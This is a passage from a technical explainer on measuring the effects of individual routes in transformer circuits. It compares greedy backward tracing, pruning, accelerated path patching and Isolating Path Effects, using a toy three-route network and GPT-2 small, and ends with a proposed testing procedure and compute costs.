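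The second answer is better for the *size* of a route's effect. Once a researcher has specified the graph, the prompts, the replacement value and the state of the other routes, r3 has one effect, which anyone can reproduce. The 85 XOR circuits do not cast doubt on that number, because each is a correct answer to a different question, namely which parts could perform the task alone. The objection does succeed against anyone who presents one of the 85 as *the* mechanism.

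A graph can still be wrong about the model, even though route effects are relative to the choice of graph. The two graphs of the Copenhagen prompt imply different results for suppressing the Copenhagen features halfway up the original model. At most one of those predictions can be right, whatever the researcher's purpose in drawing the graph.

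## Finding and testing routes at feasible cost

Once a researcher has chosen a graph and the replacement values, every route has a definite effect, but there are too many routes to measure them all. At 1,000 tests per second, testing all of GPT-2 small's roughly 10^17 routes on one pair of prompts would take about three million years.

Most of these routes are long. A route picked at random passes through 17 components on average, and short routes are much rarer.

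| Components on the route | Number of routes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 156 |
| 2 | 11,298 |
| 3 | 503,932 |
| 4 | 15,485,679 |
| Any number | about 10^17 |

At the same speed, testing every route with up to four components, in both the noising and denoising directions, would take about nine hours per pair of prompts. Four components are enough for a chain from a previous-token head through an induction head and an S-inhibition head to a name mover. But testing every route soon becomes impractical if we distinguish token positions or use a larger model, so researchers search for promising routes instead.

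### Tracing backwards from the output

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, introduced a greedy search that starts at a chosen feature and works backwards:

1. Compute how much each earlier feature, attention head and token embedding contributes to the target.
2. Keep the N largest contributions, each of which is now a path with one edge.
3. Extend every path by one step in all possible ways, score the longer paths by their path products, and again keep the best N.
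4. After a fixed number of rounds, merge the paths into a graph, counting any segment they share only once.

The work grows with N and the number of rounds, not with the number of routes. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of tracing to build a graph for each step of a model's written reasoning. A classifier trained on the graphs' summary statistics gave a wrong arithmetic step a higher error score than a correct one 92% of the time, compared with 76% for the best method without graphs. The graphs evidently contain information about errors, but this comparison did not test the scores of individual routes.

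Greedy tracing can discard important routes when their scores cancel. In a linear graph, the score of a partial path is the sum of the scores of all the complete paths that extend it. If two complete paths score +10 and −9, the partial path they share scores 1, and a search that keeps only partial paths scoring above 2 would miss both. The published algorithm also ranks signed values, so it favours routes that raise the target over routes that suppress it.

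### Pruning first

Another strategy is to shrink the graph before looking at routes. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Path*, looked for the routes behind general skills in GPT-2 small, such as induction. They began by splitting each layer into 29 parts. Because an MLP layer responds nonlinearly to the sum of its inputs, they added a "compensation" term for whatever the separate responses leave out:

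mlp(a + x) = mlp(a) + mlp(x) + compensation

This makes the split exact, but the compensation term is an interaction, and skill paths run only through the other parts. In the three-route network, H2 outputs 0 when it reads either 3 or 1 alone, so the compensation term would hold the entire 4, and r2 and r3 would receive none of it.

Chen and colleagues then pruned the graph on three versions of each text: the original, a version without the skill's pattern, and a version with only the last token. They scored each path as follows:

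skill effect = share of samples in which the path survives pruning on the original text but on neither altered text

A skill effect of 0.7 means that a path appears regularly when the model uses the skill, not that the path accounts for 70% of the output.

The paper tested the selected paths by removing all the paths for one skill at once, between 325 and 622 of them. The model then gave its original answer on at most 8% of samples, compared with 18% to 30% when 500 random paths were removed. This supports the selection as a whole. However, removing 50 random paths changed about half of the answers, and removing any one skill's paths also disrupted the samples for every other skill. The paper argues that complex skills contain simpler ones. That would explain the overlap, but so would general disruption from removing any few hundred well-connected paths.

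The search also takes many model runs. The number is proportional to the square of the number of layers times the square of the number of parts per layer, and is about 120,000 for GPT-2 small. An earlier version of the work, *Unveiling Language Skills via Path-Level Circuit Discovery* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), tried edges one by one and deleted each edge whose removal left the top prediction unchanged. If two edges do the same job, this procedure deletes whichever it tries first and keeps the other.

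A similar approach reduces the computation needed for path patching. In *APP*, Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025) first scored attention heads with two quick measures. One combines a head's weights with its activations, and the other combines its weights with the difference between its clean and corrupted activations. They then applied path patching only to heads that scored well on either measure. This accelerated path patching shrank the search space by 56% on average and cut computation by 60% to 93%.

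On the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, the accelerated version found 86% of the heads that full path patching found. In GPT-2 large it found only 48%, although every head it reported was also in the full version's circuit. The experiments covered only attention heads, so they could not find routes through MLP layers.

Both measures would also miss a dormant backup such as B in the backup network, because B is 0 in both the clean and the corrupted run.

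### Isolating Path Effects

Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, developed a method that scores one complete route without disturbing the routes that share its edges. IPE stands for Isolating Path Effects. It starts from a saved clean run and works through the components on the route in order:

1. Find the change in the first component's output when the corrupted input replaces the clean one. To remove the route's signal entirely, use minus the clean output instead.
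2. Add this change to the saved clean input of the next component on the route, and run that component alone.
3. Subtract the component's clean output from its new output. The difference is the change to pass on.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 to the end of the route, add the last change to the final residual stream, and compute the new logits.

For r3, H1's output changes by −1, so H2's input is 3 instead of 4. H2's output falls from 4 to 0, and Y falls from 5 to 1. Route r1 still carries its clean signal, even though it shares the edge from X to H1 with r3. The drop of 4 in Y matches the noising effect computed from the tree, and finding it required running only the components on the route.

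Brunello and colleagues choose which routes to score by searching backwards from the logits and extending a partial path only if its effect exceeds a threshold. They assume that no completed path has a larger effect than the partial path it extends. Cancellation can break this assumption, as with greedy tracing. They also tried a forward search guided by gradients, but it worked poorly, especially in the early layers, where the first decisions matter most.

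On the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, the search recovered 97.5% of the components in the published circuit and 47.6% of its edges. The team also entered the method in a public competition, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025). Each method is tested by keeping its top edges at nine circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model, and giving everything else its corrupted value. The performance score measures how strongly the resulting circuits favour the right answer, with the full model at 1. The distance score measures how far these circuits are from the full model, so lower is better.

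| Method | Name completion, GPT-2 small: performance / distance | Name completion, Qwen2.5: performance / distance | Multiple choice, Qwen2.5: performance / distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPE, corrupted values | 2.24 / 0.02 | 0.35 / 0.57 | 0.45 / 0.54 |
| IPE, signal removed | 0.72 / 0.28 | 0.42 / 0.58 | 0.47 / 0.53 |
| Patching each edge | 2.30 / 0.02 | 1.21 / 0.49 | 0.85 / 0.36 |
| Integrated gradients on activations | 1.82 / 0.03 | 1.63 / 0.01 | 0.77 / 0.05 |
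| Random | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.28 / 0.72 | 0.27 / 0.73 |

With corrupted values, IPE was among the best methods on GPT-2 small, but on Qwen2.5 it did only slightly better than chance on name completion. Brunello and colleagues think it found too few edges there because the model has many more layers. Lowering the threshold would find more, but the computation required grows exponentially as the threshold falls.

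These results provide little evidence about how accurate the route scores are, because the competition accepts scores only for edges. The team gave each edge the sum of the scores of all the routes that use it. In the three-route network, the edge from H2 to the output would score 8, with 4 from r2 and 4 from r3, although cutting it lowers the output by only 4.

### What a search for single routes misses

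A backward search of the three-route network finds all three routes if it starts from the clean run, but only one if it starts from the corrupted run. In the corrupted run, giving H1's direct signal to the output its clean value adds 1, and giving H2 its clean value adds 4, so the search keeps both partial paths. When it extends them to the input, r1 adds 1 but r2 and r3 each add 0, so it discards r2 and r3. A search that switches on whichever route adds most also stops after r1, leaving 4 of the total effect of 5 unexplained.

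H2 has a denoising effect of 4, but no single route into it has any effect, which is a sign that the backward search has missed something. A researcher who sees this should switch on the component's incoming routes in pairs. Here, switching on r2 and r3 together adds the missing 4.

A search from the clean run has the opposite weakness, since it misses routes that are each enough on their own. Searching from both runs handles both cases, but not a mixture of them. Suppose the output is 4 if routes a and b are both on, or if routes c and d are both on, and 0 otherwise. Switching off any one route in the clean run changes nothing, because the other pair is still on. Switching on any one route in the corrupted run also changes nothing. The noising effect, denoising effect and interaction are therefore all 0 for each of the four routes. Finding these routes requires a search over sets, such as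 the learned search in JuntaLearner.

### A procedure for testing a route

There is no accepted standard for testing a claim about a route. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, lists 13 algorithms for finding circuits and six kinds of evaluation. The procedure below combines checks from the work discussed so far, but nobody has validated it as a whole.

1. Name the graph, the candidate routes, the clean and corrupted inputs, the replacement values and the outcome measure before looking at the results.
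2. For each route, obtain four outputs: everything clean, everything corrupted, everything clean except the route, and everything corrupted except the route.
3. Report the route's noising effect, denoising effect and interaction.
4. Patch the reported routes together, in both directions, and compare the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects.
5. Repeat the measurements on prompts that played no part in choosing the routes.

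For r3, the outcome is Y, the clean input is X = 1, and the corrupted input is X = 0, which also supplies the replacement values.

| r3 | r1 and r2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 5 |
| Corrupted | Clean | 1 |
| Clean | Corrupted | 0 |
| Corrupted | Corrupted | 0 |

The noising effect is 5 − 1 = 4, the denoising effect is 0 − 0 = 0, and the interaction is 4 − 0 = 4. So r3 has an effect only in combination with something else, which these numbers don't identify.

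The joint test in step 4 indicates that r2 and r3 work only together. Noising either one alone causes a drop of 4, and noising both also causes a drop of 4, not 8. Denoising either one alone adds nothing, but denoising both adds 4. Testing r1 jointly with either route gives exactly the sum of their separate effects, so r1 is not part of this interaction.

Step 4 is necessary because a single interaction score can identify the wrong heads, as it would have in GPT-2 small. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report that three of the backup heads have negative interactions, a possible sign that they stand in for the name movers, but disabling the name movers changes these heads' noising effects by at most 0.02. It raises the noising effect of another backup head, L10H2, from 0.05 to 0.31, even though that head's interaction is only −0.07.

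Several existing studies use methods that step 5 could follow. Darade and Thorat chose attention connections by their effect on one set of problems and then tested those connections on another set. Of the 18 types of connection found in any of their three models, 17 appeared in all three. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, repeatedly resampled the prompts and kept only edges whose scores had a consistent sign. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* extracts a separate circuit for each prompt and keeps components that appear in at least a chosen share of those circuits.

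*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual workflow assumes a single mechanism performs the whole task. If a route has an effect of 4 on half of the prompts and 0 on the rest, its average effect is 2, but it does not have that effect on any prompt. A researcher should therefore report the spread of effects as well as the mean.

### Counting the runs

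Each pair of prompts requires one clean run and one corrupted run, plus two patched runs for every candidate route and two for the joint test. With k routes, the total is 2k + 4 runs.

| Test of 20 routes | Runs per pair of prompts | Runs for 500 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Each route alone, and all 20 together | 44 | 22,000 |
| Also every pair of routes | 424 | 212,000 |
| Every combination of routes | about 1 million | about 500 million |

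The first two rows are easily feasible for a small model. The patched runs can also take much less compute than full runs, because the method of Brunello and colleagues recomputes only the components on the route. After the clean and corrupted runs, r3 requires only two more evaluations of H2, one with z = 3 and one with z = 1. The same method gives denoising effects if one starts from the corrupted run and passes on the clean signal.

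When a joint test covers several routes that meet at a component, the researcher must add up the incoming changes before running that component. In the three-route network, noising r2 changes z by −3 and noising r3 changes it by −1. Together they lower z from 4 to 0 and the output of H2 by 4. Running H2 separately for each change and adding the results would incorrectly give a drop of 8.

### When a path product is good enough

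The procedure starts from a short list of routes, which path products can generate with little compute. Building an attribution graph takes one backward pass for each target node, and Hanna and Ameisen limit these passes to the 7,500 most influential features. Once the graph is built, scoring a route requires only multiplication.

The graph also shows which products are unreliable: those for routes that contribute more to some feature's preactivation than the margin by which that preactivation exceeds its threshold. On the clean input, H2's preactivation is 4 and its threshold is 3.5, so the margin is 0.5. Since r3 contributes 1 and r2 contributes 3, removing either signal would switch H2 off, and neither product predicts the noising effect. If the threshold were 2.5, the margin would be 1.5, and the product of 1 for r3 would be exactly right, but the product for r2 would still be wrong.

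To predict denoising effects, the researcher needs to repeat the same check on the corrupted run, where a route's signal may switch a feature on. Neither check covers attention, so the researcher should also compare the attention patterns in the two runs. Path products should be adequate for a first ranking if the attention patterns hardly change, every feature stays on the same side of its threshold, and the error nodes are small.

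These scores are a poor reason to rule a route out, since every route through an inactive feature scores 0. *EAP-GP* finds a related problem with other gradient-based scores, which can vanish or stop responding to changes in the input, making the ranking of edges unreliable.

One safeguard is to test a random sample of the routes the screen rejected. If none of 100 such routes has a large effect, a researcher can be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of the rejected routes do. But if the screen rejected nearly all of the 16 million routes with up to four components in GPT-2 small, about 480,000 of them could still have large effects.
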